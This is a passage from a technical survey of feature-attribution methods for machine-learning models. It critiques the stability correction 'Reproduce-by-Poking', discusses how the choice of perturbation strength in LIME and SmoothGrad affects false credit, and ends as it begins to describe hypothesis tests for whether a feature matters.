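In 2025, Tan and colleagues proposed Reproduce-by-Poking, an addition to existing explainers that tests whether a credit survives small changes to the input. It starts by running the explainer on the original input, which gives feature $i$ a baseline credit $a_i$. It then makes slightly altered copies of the input, keeps those for which the model's prediction stays the same, and runs the explainer again on each. With $K$ such copies, the mean deviation of the credit is

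$$d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|a_i^{(k)} - a_i\big|$$

where $a_i^{(k)}$ is the credit on copy $k$. The adjusted credit is

$$\hat a_i = \frac{a_i}{1 + \lambda d_i}$$

The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets how heavily the method penalises instability. A credit that never changes keeps its full value, and no credit increases. Using only copies with the same prediction makes sense because a different prediction could reasonably have a different explanation. Tan and colleagues tried noise levels from 1 to 9 percent.

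The method only needs the explainer's output, so it works with black-box explainers, but it multiplies the number of queries they make. If LIME uses 1,000 queries for one explanation, explaining the original input and 20 altered copies takes 21,000.

Four made-up features illustrate the formula with $\lambda = 5$. A feature is labeled "true" if the model uses it and "false" if the model ignores it.

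| Feature | Original credit | Mean deviation | Adjusted credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, fairly stable | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| False, unstable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| False, stable | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| True, in a curved region | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The formula reduces the unstable false credit by more than two-thirds, as intended, but it makes the overall ranking worse. Both true features originally ranked above both false ones. After the correction, a false feature ranks first, and one true feature is barely ahead of the other false one.

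Unstable false credits often come from using too few samples. In the earlier example, where an ignored feature's Shapley value had a standard deviation of 0.22, an unlucky run might give it 0.44. Fresh runs on slightly altered inputs would scatter around zero, so the mean deviation would be about 0.44 and the adjusted credit 0.14. This is an improvement, but a user with 20 such reruns could average them with the original and get about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Reproduce-by-Poking does worse because it keeps the unlucky first score as its starting point.

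Stable false attributions come from errors that recur in every run. For example, occluding the ignored collarbone with the grey square would give it the same score on every slightly noisy copy of the X-ray. The mean deviation is then zero, so the false attribution stays the same for any value of $\lambda$.

Conditional replacement gives an even less welcome result. In the earlier example of a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores the correlated $x_2$, it produces the Shapley values

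$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.45x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.45x_2$$

or 0.55 and 0.45 at the input $(1,1)$. Now add independent normal noise with an average size of 0.05 to each feature. The credit of $x_1$ moves by 0.055 on average, because it depends on both features, while the credit of $x_2$ moves by only 0.023. With $\lambda = 5$, the adjusted credits are 0.43 and 0.40. The correction has taken more from the feature the model uses than from the one it ignores, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.03.

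A true credit can be unstable because the model is curved. For example, if a model returns $f(x) = x^2$ and an explainer reports the gradient, $2x$, the credit at $x = 0.2$ is 0.40. Moving $x$ up or down by 0.3 changes the credit by 0.60, to 1.0 or −0.2, so the adjusted credit is 0.10, even though $x$ is the model's only input. If $x$ normally runs from −5 to 5, each shift in $x$ is just 3% of its range. The output stays between 0.01 and 0.25, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would keep its prediction on both perturbed copies.

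A test can treat such features more fairly by accounting for how much else changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, measure the change in an explanation relative to the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. When $x$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the output grows more than sixfold, so a large change in the credit does not indicate a fault. Reproduce-by-Poking does not adjust for this when the predicted class stays the same. A black-box explainer could measure the change relative to the input or the output, but not relative to the internal representation.

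The formula is also sensitive to units. If the explainer reports percentage points instead of fractions, the fairly stable true feature has a credit of 40 and a mean deviation of 10. With $\lambda$ still at 5, its adjusted credit falls from 27 points to 0.8, while the stable false feature keeps its credit of 30. Anyone who changes the scale of the output has to choose $\lambda$ again.

### The guarantee

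Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the adjusted credit of a spurious feature goes to zero. This happens only if $\lambda d$ grows without limit, which requires $d$ to be above zero. The proof ensures this by assuming that the credits of spurious features are unstable. The definitions of spurious and ignored features don't guarantee this instability, as the grey square and the correlated pair both show.

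The same limit also removes true credits. With $\lambda = 100$, the fairly stable true feature in the table has a credit of 0.036, the unstable false feature 0.006 and the true feature in the curved region 0.007. The stable false feature still has 0.30, now more than eight times as much as any other. As $\lambda$ grows, the method in effect ranks the features whose credits change at all by $a/d$, the size of the credit relative to its instability, which would be sensible if all the errors were noise.

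The proof also relies on how much the model's output changes when the feature changes. This is the right quantity to measure, but the formula doesn't include it. Two features with the same $a$ and $d$ get the same adjusted credit even if changing one moves the output by 0.50 and changing the other has no effect. Measuring the output change directly would work better for the four features in the table. Changing either true feature moves the output and changing either false one does not, so this test would sort them correctly unless one of the true features had a backup like the second lung shadow.

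### Is a stable explanation more likely to be true?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that without robustness, the same behaviour can have several different interpretations. Robustness should therefore help researchers find faithful interpretations, which reflect how the model reached its output. The argument works well for errors that differ from run to run, since a credit of 0.44 in one run and −0.20 in the next can't both be right if the model's behaviour has barely changed. It is much weaker for errors that all the runs share.

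Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measured stability and faithfulness separately. Their measure of instability, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input is changed by up to a chosen distance. A constant explanation minimises it. For example, an explainer that highlighted the centre of the image for every model and every image would be perfectly stable, and Reproduce-by-Poking would leave all of its credits unchanged.

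For faithfulness, they change the input by a random amount $I$ and compare the change in output that the attribution predicts with the one that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Moderate smoothing can improve both max-sensitivity and infidelity, for which lower values are better. On images of handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over noisy copies cut its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same averaging roughly halved max-sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but reduced infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24.

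The most faithful explanation in the ImageNet comparison was also the least stable. Yeh and colleagues designed it to predict the effect of removing square patches. Its infidelity was 0.04, far below the others, but its max-sensitivity was the highest at 1.33. It had an advantage because it directly minimised infidelity, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that instability is a sign that an explanation is false.

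They also ran a small study in which 16 people used explanations to work out whether a model relied on a picture or on its caption. Participants were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient and 50% with the smoothed gradient, the same as guessing. With an explanation designed to minimise infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. Smoothing made the gradient more stable but barely helped participants find out what the model used.

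Smoothing replaces an unstable credit with an average, so one that swings between 0.2 and 0.6 ends up near 0.4, whereas Reproduce-by-Poking shrinks it towards zero. *RoSHAP* (2026) also rewards stability, by repeating the SHAP analysis many times (50 in one image experiment) and favouring features whose credit is consistently present, strong and stable. According to the paper, this helps to separate consistent signals from features credited by chance. Repetition cannot expose a mistake that every run makes.

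Repeated runs can share mistakes that come from whatever stays the same between them. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compared LIME's own sampler for generating altered inputs with one that resamples from the data, using 250 cases from Adult, a census dataset often used to predict income. The two samplers led to different top-ranked features in 90% of cases. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's altered inputs as unusual, compared with 4% of the resampled ones and 10% of held-out real cases. Yet the two surrogates predicted the model's output about equally well, with an average difference in squared error of 0.011. The samplers differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused these results. But Reproduce-by-Poking reruns the same explainer with the same sampler, so a feature could rank first in every run even though another would rank first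 with a different sampler.

### Did it work?

Tan and colleagues developed the method to reduce what they call explanatory inversion. An explanation should trace how the inputs led to the output. In an inverted explanation, the explainer starts from the output and finds features that seem to justify it. For example, it might credit a watermark because it correlates with pneumonia, even though the classifier doesn't use the watermark. *Probing to Refine* (2026) uses the term differently, for a way of writing probing questions to train small language models.

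An inversion score measures the problem by combining how much the explanation relies on the model's output with how far it departs from the real relationship between inputs and output. A higher score is worse, and zero would mean no inversion.

The part about reliance on the output is hard to interpret. If a model returns $x_1$, and $x_1$ averages zero, then the correct Shapley value of $x_1$ under independent replacement is $x_1$ itself, so the correct explanation tracks the output perfectly. More generally, Shapley values add up to the difference between the output and its average, so they have to follow the output to some extent. Any measure that treats such tracking as a fault will give correct explanations a score above zero.

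The experiments covered tabular data, images and text, and the results table has 15 rows for different combinations of model and explainer. The models included a random forest (which averages the answers of many decision trees), a convolutional neural network for images, and TinyBERT, a small language model. Tan and colleagues injected a spurious feature at test time and measured how much the inversion score rose, first with the explainer alone and then with Reproduce-by-Poking added to it.

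Their main result is an average reduction of 1.8 percentage points in the extra inversion caused by the injected feature, not in the inversion score itself. For example, suppose the score is 40% on clean data and 46% after the injection, so the extra inversion is 6 points. If the corrected explainer scores 37% on clean data and 41.2% after the injection, the extra inversion is 4.2 points, a reduction of 1.8. In the actual results, the overall scores mostly fell too, but they stayed well above zero.

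The correction also failed in 4 of the 15 rows, which is not visible in the average. The extra inversion grew in both random-forest rows, for LIME on the convolutional network, and for LIME on TinyBERT, so the correction made those explanations more vulnerable to the injected feature. The random forest may be a bad match for the method because its output moves in steps. A small change to a feature near one of the forest's thresholds can make the output jump, along with the credits of the features the forest uses. A feature that appears in none of the trees has no thresholds to cross, so its credit may be steadier. That would produce the pattern in the table of four features, but the results alone don't establish this explanation.

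### Did the models ignore the injected features?

These results concern false positives only if the models ignored the features that Tan and colleagues injected. Because the features were injected at test time, the models can't have learned to use this correlation during training. They may still have responded to the features, since a patch added to a photograph or a word added to a sentence can make the input unlike the training data, and models often react to such inputs.

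A feature that was unrelated to the label in training can still affect the output later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simple two-layer neural network in *Feature Contamination*. In their data, core features determine the label and background features are independent of it. Individual neurons tend to become more active for one class than for another, so the training updates from the background features don't cancel out, and the network learns these features along with the core ones. The background features lie between 0 and 1 during training and between −1 and 0 at test time. The network does well on data like its training data but fails when the range shifts. Linear networks don't have this problem. A dummy column in a table could therefore affect a neural network's output when an experimenter gives it unusual values.

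Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the label. Its creators had wrongly assumed that explanations of a model trained on it should attribute its predictions entirely to the background. Zhou and colleagues found that such a model could be highly accurate with only the background or only the animal, so attributing its predictions to the animal might well have been correct.

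The direct test can show whether a model responds to the injected feature. Adebayo and colleagues used it with their hospital tag before they accepted a model as normal, but Tan and colleagues report no such check. If some of their models did respond to the feature, some of the attribution to it was correct, and a method that reduced that attribution made the explanation worse.

### The measure of success also depends on perturbation

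Faithfulness, the other half of the inversion score, compares the attribution with how the output changes when the input is perturbed. This isn't completely circular, because Reproduce-by-Poking uses changes in the explanation instead. But the score has the same weakness as the deletion test, because the mask itself can change the output.

The replacement rule can also determine which explanation looks right. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input $(6, 1)$, replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 6, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it by 3, so an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first looks right. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 0.5 on average for $x_1$ and by 1.5 for $x_2$, so the opposite ranking looks right. Both tests describe the model correctly, but the first measures how much each feature contributes relative to zero, while the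 second measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients get the best possible score when the test replaces features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when the test adds uniform noise. They also scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking depended heavily on the replacement rule. None of the existing rules they tested removed information well without producing off-distribution images.

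Even with the rule fixed, standard criteria for scoring the result can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows. For example, one explanation of the classifier with two lung shadows and a watermark names only the left shadow, and another names only the watermark. Sufficiency measures how much the output drops when the tester keeps only the named feature, and a smaller drop is better. The drop is 0.3 for the shadow and 0.6 for the watermark, so the shadow explanation scores better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops when the tester deletes the named feature, and a larger drop is better. The drop is 0 for the shadow and 0.3 for the watermark, so the watermark explanation scores better.

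Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion should be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat perturbation scores as one kind of evidence about what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure of an explanation's quality. By that standard, an average improvement of 1.8 points is weak support for Reproduce-by-Poking. It would be more convincing if it appeared with several replacement rules and on models that had passed the direct test for ignoring the injected feature.

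## How strong should the perturbation be?

An example model has two features and outputs 1 when $x_1$ is above 0 and $x_2$ is within $L$ of 0, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is $(1, 0)$, where the output is 1. A tester moves one feature at a time up and down by a step $h$, and counts that feature as relevant if either move changes the output. In real data, $x_1$ ranges from −4 to 4.

Suppose that $L = 2$ and that $x_2$ always stays within 1 of 0 in real data. Then $x_2$ never reaches the limit, so the model uses only $x_1$ on this data. With a step of 0.5, $x_1$ only moves to 0.5 or 1.5 and the output stays at 1, so the tester fails to detect that the model uses $x_1$. A step of 1.5 gives the right answer for both features. A step of 3 pushes $x_2$ past the limit, to a value that never occurs in real data, and the tester wrongly concludes that the model uses $x_2$.

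Now suppose that $L = 0.8$ and that real values of $x_2$ stay within 0.7. The model still ignores $x_2$, but no single step size works for both features, because the tester needs a step of at least 1 to find $x_1$ and at most 0.8 to avoid flagging $x_2$.

| Limit $L$ | Step $h$ | $x_1$ (used) | $x_2$ (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | missed | no credit |
| 2 | 1.5 | credited | no credit |
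| 2 | 3 | credited | false credit |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | missed | no credit |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | missed | false credit |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | credited | false credit |

The same problem can arise when the input changes. With $L = 2$ and the input $(3, 0)$, the tester needs a step of at least 3 for $x_1$, which is too large for $x_2$. Using a separate step for each feature, such as 3 for $x_1$ and 0.7 for $x_2$, solves the problem for both inputs, but the tester has to know each feature's range in real data. Even the correct answer at $L = 2$ and $h = 1.5$ was partly luck, because the test queried the model at $x_2 = 1.5$, outside the realistic range, and the model happened to behave normally there.

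Missing $x_1$ with a small step is not always a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues define sensitivity relative to a chosen distance, and the model is insensitive to $x_1$ within 0.5 of this input. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a small pay rise would change the decision needs a short distance, while an auditor who wants to know whether income matters at all needs a long one. The choice of distance does not justify the false credit given to $x_2$.

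### Width, noise and masked area

LIME's kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly an altered input loses weight as it gets further from the original. For images, one common kernel gives an image with $m$ hidden patches the weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$. Changing the width changes only these weights, not the altered images, which hide half the patches on average.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so the strength of its perturbation is the size of the noise. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) expresses this as the standard deviation of the noise divided by the range of pixel values. For occlusion and similar methods, the strength is the fraction of the input they hide. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) recounts earlier work in which grey squares of different sizes highlighted different parts of the same image.

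Noise and masking can be compared by how far they move an image from the original. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, and hidden patches turn black. Adding 10% noise (a standard deviation of 0.1) then moves the image by about 20% of its length as a vector. Hiding one of 49 equal patches moves it by about 14%, and hiding half of them by about 71%. Two images at the same distance from the original may still differ in how strange they are to a classifier, which may cope with faint noise everywhere but fail on one black square.

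There is no accepted rule for choosing LIME's width. *Green LIME* (2025) says that a very nonlinear model needs a small width, but that a reasonable width is hard or impossible to specify when the shape of the model is unknown, which is the usual reason for running LIME. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) says the best available strategy is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, but warns that this invites bias. This strategy is a poor way to look for false credit, because a user who expects the classifier to rely on the lungs will settle on a width that highlights the lungs.

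### Why a narrow neighbourhood makes LIME unstable

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) fitted a polynomial to 20 points from the curve $y = x\sin x + 10$, treated the polynomial as the black box, and ran LIME on it at many widths. At each width they recorded $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the model's outputs that LIME's line reproduces) and an index of how closely the coefficients agree across repeated runs. As the width grew, the fit got worse but the coefficients agreed more closely. The fit got worse because a curve bends further from a straight line over a longer stretch. The coefficients agreed more closely because points that are more spread out determine the line's slope more precisely.

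OptiLIME lets the user choose a minimum fit, such as an $R^2$ of 0.9, and searches for the largest width that reaches it. Visani and colleagues tried it on a model of death risk trained on health records from 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the risk score by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The explanation for the younger person needed a narrower width to reach the same fit and was less stable. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

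This makes the choice explicit, but a good fit doesn't rule out false credit. LIME computes $R^2$ on its own altered inputs, some of which may be unrealistic. If the model ignores a feature on realistic inputs but responds to it on unrealistic ones, crediting the feature improves the fit. OptiLIME would then treat the false credit as part of a faithful explanation.

Tan, Tian and Li (*GLIME*, 2023) traced the instability of narrow widths to the weights. With 20 patches and LIME's default image width of 0.25, a picture with half its patches hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and a picture with one hidden patch gets about $10^{-7}$. Only about 2 random masks in 100,000 hide fewer than two patches, so a run of 1,000 samples will probably contain no pictures with noticeable weight.

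LIME also uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. When the weighted errors are this small, the penalty dominates and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, so their order becomes random. On photographs, even with more than 2,000 samples, two runs with different random seeds typically shared only about 11 of their top 20 patches (a Jaccard index of about 0.4). LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero at this width. Visani and colleagues had noticed this effect three years earlier and recommended dropping the penalty, since the model's outputs contain no random noise for it to suppress.

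One version of GLIME builds LIME's sample weights into the sampling distribution. It keeps each patch visible with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, so most samples are close to the original, and all samples count equally. Tan, Tian and Li prove that this converges to the same explanation as LIME, and they report stable results with 200 to 400 samples. But at the default width $\sigma$, the formula hides each patch only about once in nine million draws. If their code follows the formula, a few hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original image, and the explanation would be repeatable but contain no information about the patches. At a width of 1, the formula hides each patch 27% of the time, so stable results are more informative.

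The weights also can't make LIME's samples local. On ImageNet, the altered images lay at a distance of about 0.7 times the length of the original, as expected when half of an image is hidden. A second version, GLIME-Gauss, instead adds normal noise to the original image and weights every sample equally. Its explanations matched the model best at distances larger than the chosen $\sigma$. This makes sense when there are many features, because noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $D$ pixels moves the whole image by about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$.

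### How much noise?

Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise level by eye. On photographs, 10% to 20% noise seemed to give sharp maps that kept the structure of the image, though the best level varied by image. Averaging over more than 50 noisy copies made little further visible difference. They added noise because the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average may describe the model better than the gradient at a single point.

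More noise takes the average further from that point. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove an upper bound on the distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient map that grows in proportion to $\sigma$. They also prove that smoothing tightens a bound on how much the map depends on which examples the model was trained on. They conclude that a scientist looking for patterns that hold across models should prefer stability, while an engineer debugging one model should stay close to its gradient. The engineer has more reason to avoid heavy smoothing, because maps that look the same for two models can hide that only one of them uses a watermark.

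Noise can also push input values outside their valid range. For example, adding noise to a black pixel will often make its value negative. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values leave noise in the map that no amount of averaging removes. It found them in almost every SmoothGrad map, in proportions as high as 12.6%.

A black-box explainer can do the same job as SmoothGrad. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds normal noise to continuous features and fits an unweighted line to the outputs. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same score for feature $i$:

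$$\phi_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is the noisy input. The score is the slope of the best straight line through the outputs. The match with SmoothGrad breaks down if the model's output jumps, as a random forest's does, because the gradient is then zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. C-LIME still works in that case.

The formula gives exact C-LIME scores for the opening model with $L = 2$. At the input $(1, 0.5)$:

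| Noise $\sigma$ | Score of $x_1$ (used) | Score of $x_2$ (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | −0.009 |
| 1 | 0.224 | −0.094 |

With little noise, C-LIME barely detects $x_1$. With $\sigma = 1$, it detects $x_1$ but gives the ignored feature 42% as much credit. Normal noise has no sharp cut-off, so some draws always pass the limit, and false credit grows gradually with $\sigma$ instead of appearing at one step size. At $(1, 0)$ the score of $x_2$ would be zero for any amount of noise, because the effects of the limits on either side cancel out. This would hide $x_2$ even if real data did cross the limits.

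The theory and the experiments on C-LIME seem to conflict about small noise. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove that when the input moves a little, the ideal explanation changes by at most $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$ times the distance moved, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope. Halving the noise level $\sigma$ therefore doubles the bound. Their bound on the number of samples also grows when the noise becomes very small. But on data about Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, both methods stabilized with fewer samples at a variance of 0.01 than at 0.1 or 1. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the sample bound is pessimistic because it covers the worst case.

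The shape of the model probably matters as well. Their model was a small, smooth neural network, which is nearly straight over a short distance, so a few samples are enough to find its slope. In the opening model, small noise rarely reaches the threshold, so most short runs would find no effect. Narrowing the neighbourhood hurt LIME but helped C-LIME because LIME keeps its distant samples and gives them almost no weight, whereas C-LIME draws new samples closer to the input.

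### A flat curve on one task

Reproduce-by-Poking, which reduces a feature's credit if slight changes to the input alter that credit, also has a noise setting. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied it from 1% to 9% in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* and found that the inversion score barely changed. They take this as a sign that the method isn't sensitive to the exact noise level, and use 5% by default.

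The test used one neural network and one synthetic table with six features, two of which determined the target. The flat result may not carry over to images, text, or models with sharp thresholds. In the opening example, 1% to 9% of the range of $x_1$ is a step of 0.08 to 0.72, and the tester misses $x_1$ at every step in that range, so a plot of the result would be flat even though every point on it was wrong.

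The score also does not reflect some effects of noise. Where credits vary smoothly, doubling the noise roughly doubles each credit's deviation, which has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\lambda$. But if all the credits shrink by the same factor, the score stays the same, because its faithfulness part divides by the total credit and its other part is a correlation. A plot showing the credits of the two real features separately from those of the four irrelevant ones at each noise level would be more useful.

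### How much to hide

Hiding one patch at a time keeps the image close to the original but misses redundant features, like the shadows on both lungs. Hiding many patches can reveal those features but worsens the missingness bias. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, divided each of 1,000 photographs into about 49 segments and compared several fractions of the segments hidden, using three image classifiers. They scored an explanation by covering the image step by step, once from the least important pixels and once from the most important, and taking the difference in the classifier's average confidence between the two runs.

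With about 50 queries per image, hiding one segment at a time scored 13.3 percentage points and hiding all but one scored 14.9. Hiding a random half scored 16.0 when the explainer averaged the outputs, but only 6.8 when it fitted a linear model, as LIME does. A linear model of 49 segments has 50 unknowns, so 50 queries are too few to average out errors.

With 400 queries each, masks hiding a random half of the segments scored between 22.3 and 24.1, while a scheme that starts with the masks hiding the fewest and the most segments and works inwards scored between 9.0 and 17.3. Moderate masking was clearly better by this measure. However, the measure covers more and more of the image with a flat colour, so it may give higher scores to explanations built from similar pictures. It can't show whether the extra credit went to segments that the classifier uses on whole photographs.

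### Following the response as the image appears

Any single strength gives only one reading. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, instead follows the model's response from a nearly blank input to a complete one. The method starts with a pair of inputs that differ in one factor, such as an X-ray with and without a watermark. Both begin as the same blurred image, and DECAF reveals them in matching stages. If $q$ is the model's score and $t$ runs from 0 (blurred) to 1 (complete), the response at stage $t$ is

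$$r(t) = q\big(x^+(t)\big) - q\big(x^-(t)\big)$$

The final difference, $d = r(1)$, is the result of the direct test with and without the watermark. If $d$ is at least as large as a chosen threshold, DECAF counts responses with the same sign as $d$ as evidence and responses with the opposite sign as contradiction. Otherwise, it counts every response along the way as fragility. Evidence, contradiction and fragility always add up to the total size of the response.

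Here are two invented classifiers, with the difference that the watermark makes to the probability of pneumonia at each stage:

| Share revealed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

With each stage weighted equally, classifiers A and B both have an average response of 0.12. For A, 0.11 of this is evidence and 0.01 is contradiction. For B, all of it is fragility. An explainer that averaged the size of the responses would give the watermark the same credit for both classifiers, although B doesn't respond to it on the finished X-ray.

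The method was tested on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes with versions that keep the object and replace the background. The audit covered 72 models, 32 of them in more detail. It labelled each case by how the model responded to a new background. One label applied when a background from a random class changed the prediction or cut the probability of the right class by at least 0.20, and another when the model switched to the class of the new background. The fragility label applied when the new background made a difference of less than 0.02, but blurring, noise or a similar distortion changed the prediction or moved the probability by at least 0.20.

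You then matched cases with different labels whose total responses were within 5% of each other, which gave 8,289 comparisons. DECAF's largest part agreed with the label in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the total response alone. That baseline is easy to beat, because a single total can't favour any of the three labels and scores about as well as guessing. Some of the 96.4% also follows from the definitions, since cases labelled as fragility have a final difference below 0.02 and DECAF counts everything on such a pair as fragility. For detecting reliance on the background, the final difference alone did better than DECAF's evidence, scoring 0.960 against 0.930 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

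You's comparison of two ways of revealing the image is more informative about strength. The models and finished pairs stayed the same, but the images were revealed patch by patch instead of being sharpened all at once. The total response rose by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed, while contradiction grew about 1.8-fold and fragility more than fourfold, and You attributes the increase mainly to fragility. Model rankings by total response had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.26 between the two methods, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for rankings by evidence. An auditor comparing models by total response could therefore reverse their order just by changing how the images are revealed.

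Fragility alone isn't enough to determine its cause. Lei You says it could come from strange partial images, a prediction near a decision boundary, or badly calibrated probabilities. It can also come from a feature the model uses. In the X-ray with shadows on both lungs, erasing only the left one leaves the final output unchanged. But if DECAF reveals the left lung first, the left shadow changes the output at that stage, and DECAF classifies a true dependence as fragility. Setting every fragile credit to zero would remove that dependence from the explanation.

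The intermediate stages are most useful when someone will apply the explanation to a different kind of change from the one the explainer made. On pictures of artificial birds, where the scoring altered parts differently from the explainer, five stages raised the correlation with the correct ranking from 0.324 to 0.403. On ImageNet, where the scoring removed the same patches in the same way, the final difference alone scored 0.371 and five stages scored 0.367.

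### Choosing a strength

A tester can try many perturbation strengths rather than rely on one, and record where credit for each feature appears and disappears. *Extremal Contours* (2025) does this by varying the area of a mask and tracing how faithfulness changes as the highlighted region grows. When testing for false credit, the sweep should run separately for each feature, from a negligible change to the edge of that feature's realistic range.

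This solves the case that no single step could. With $L = 0.8$ and the input $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ earns credit for every step from 1 to 5, and a step of 5 takes it to −4, its lowest realistic value. $x_2$ earns credit only for steps above 0.8, but steps above 0.7 are unrealistic for it. A report that gives both ranges for each feature lets the reader accept the credit for $x_1$ and reject the credit for $x_2$, while a single score per feature hides the difference.

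With LIME, the tester can try many widths without extra queries by reweighting the same samples. With noise or masking, each new strength needs new queries, so ten strengths need ten times as many as one. A tester using LIME should also report how many samples have substantial weight at each width, for example by giving the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. This equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one sample dominates. Reporting it would immediately expose the problem with the default image width.

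A single summary of the sweep can hide a narrow range of widths in which the top feature changes. Zhao and colleagues measure robustness to LIME's width by drawing random pairs of widths and taking the median change in the explanation per unit of width, which could be low even if such a range exists. *Regional Explanations* (2026) shows on a German credit dataset that changing the width changes LIME's coefficients, and points out that nobody knows the true local importance needed to choose the right width. Reporting the results at all the widths at least prevents a tester from quietly picking the one with the most convenient answer.

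A credit that survives the sweep still needs a realism check, and checking each feature's range is not enough when features are correlated. One useful check, from *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, takes the 150 real cases nearest to the input and shuffles the values within each column, so every value is still real but the combinations may not be. It then compares how far LIME's coefficients move after shuffling with how far they move when another sample of whole cases is drawn. If shuffling moves a credit much more than redrawing does, the credit depends on unrealistic combinations, though this doesn't prove it is false.

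The tester can also keep the altered inputs realistic from the start. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), a study of frost prediction, groups the validation data into clusters of about ten cases and uses the central cases of neighbouring clusters to guide the changes. It recommends at least 100 altered inputs per explanation. For images, a generative model can fill in the hidden parts with plausible content, but Sarpong and Commey point out that someone then has to verify the generative model. If it has learned that stamped X-rays usually show pneumonia, it may add a shadow to the lung whenever it restores the stamp, and the explanation will attribute the shadow's effect on the prediction to the stamp.

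## Can the share of false positives be kept below a set level?

The more features a tester checks, the more will look important by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that attribution methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and argues that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) had already proposed doing this with one hypothesis test per feature, while trying to keep the false discovery rate below a level the user chooses.

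The test replaces a patch of an X-ray with plausible alternatives, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and compares the classifier's outputs with its output for the original image. Suppose the patch shows a shadow and the classifier gives a 0.9 probability of pneumonia. If 199 versions with ordinary-looking lung in that patch all score below 0.9, the original output is unusually high, and the test counts the shadow as important. If many of them score 0.9 or more, the test doesn't count the shadow as important.

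Formally, the replacement for feature $i$ comes from a distribution $Q$ that depends on the other features, $x_{-i}$. The null hypothesis is that the real output is just like the outputs with a replacement:

$$H_0:\; f(X) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde X_i, x_{-i}), \qquad \tilde X_i \sim Q(X_i \mid x_{-i})$$

The left side is the distribution the real output came from, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The full null hypothesis also includes the case where real outputs tend to be lower, so rejecting it means the feature's real value pushed the output up. A two-sided version tests for changes in either direction.

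### The Interpretability Randomization Test

This test draws $K$ replacements for feature $i$, runs the model on each, and counts how many of the outputs $\tilde y^{(k)}$ are at least as high as the real one:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde y^{(k)} \ge f(x)\}}{K+1}$$

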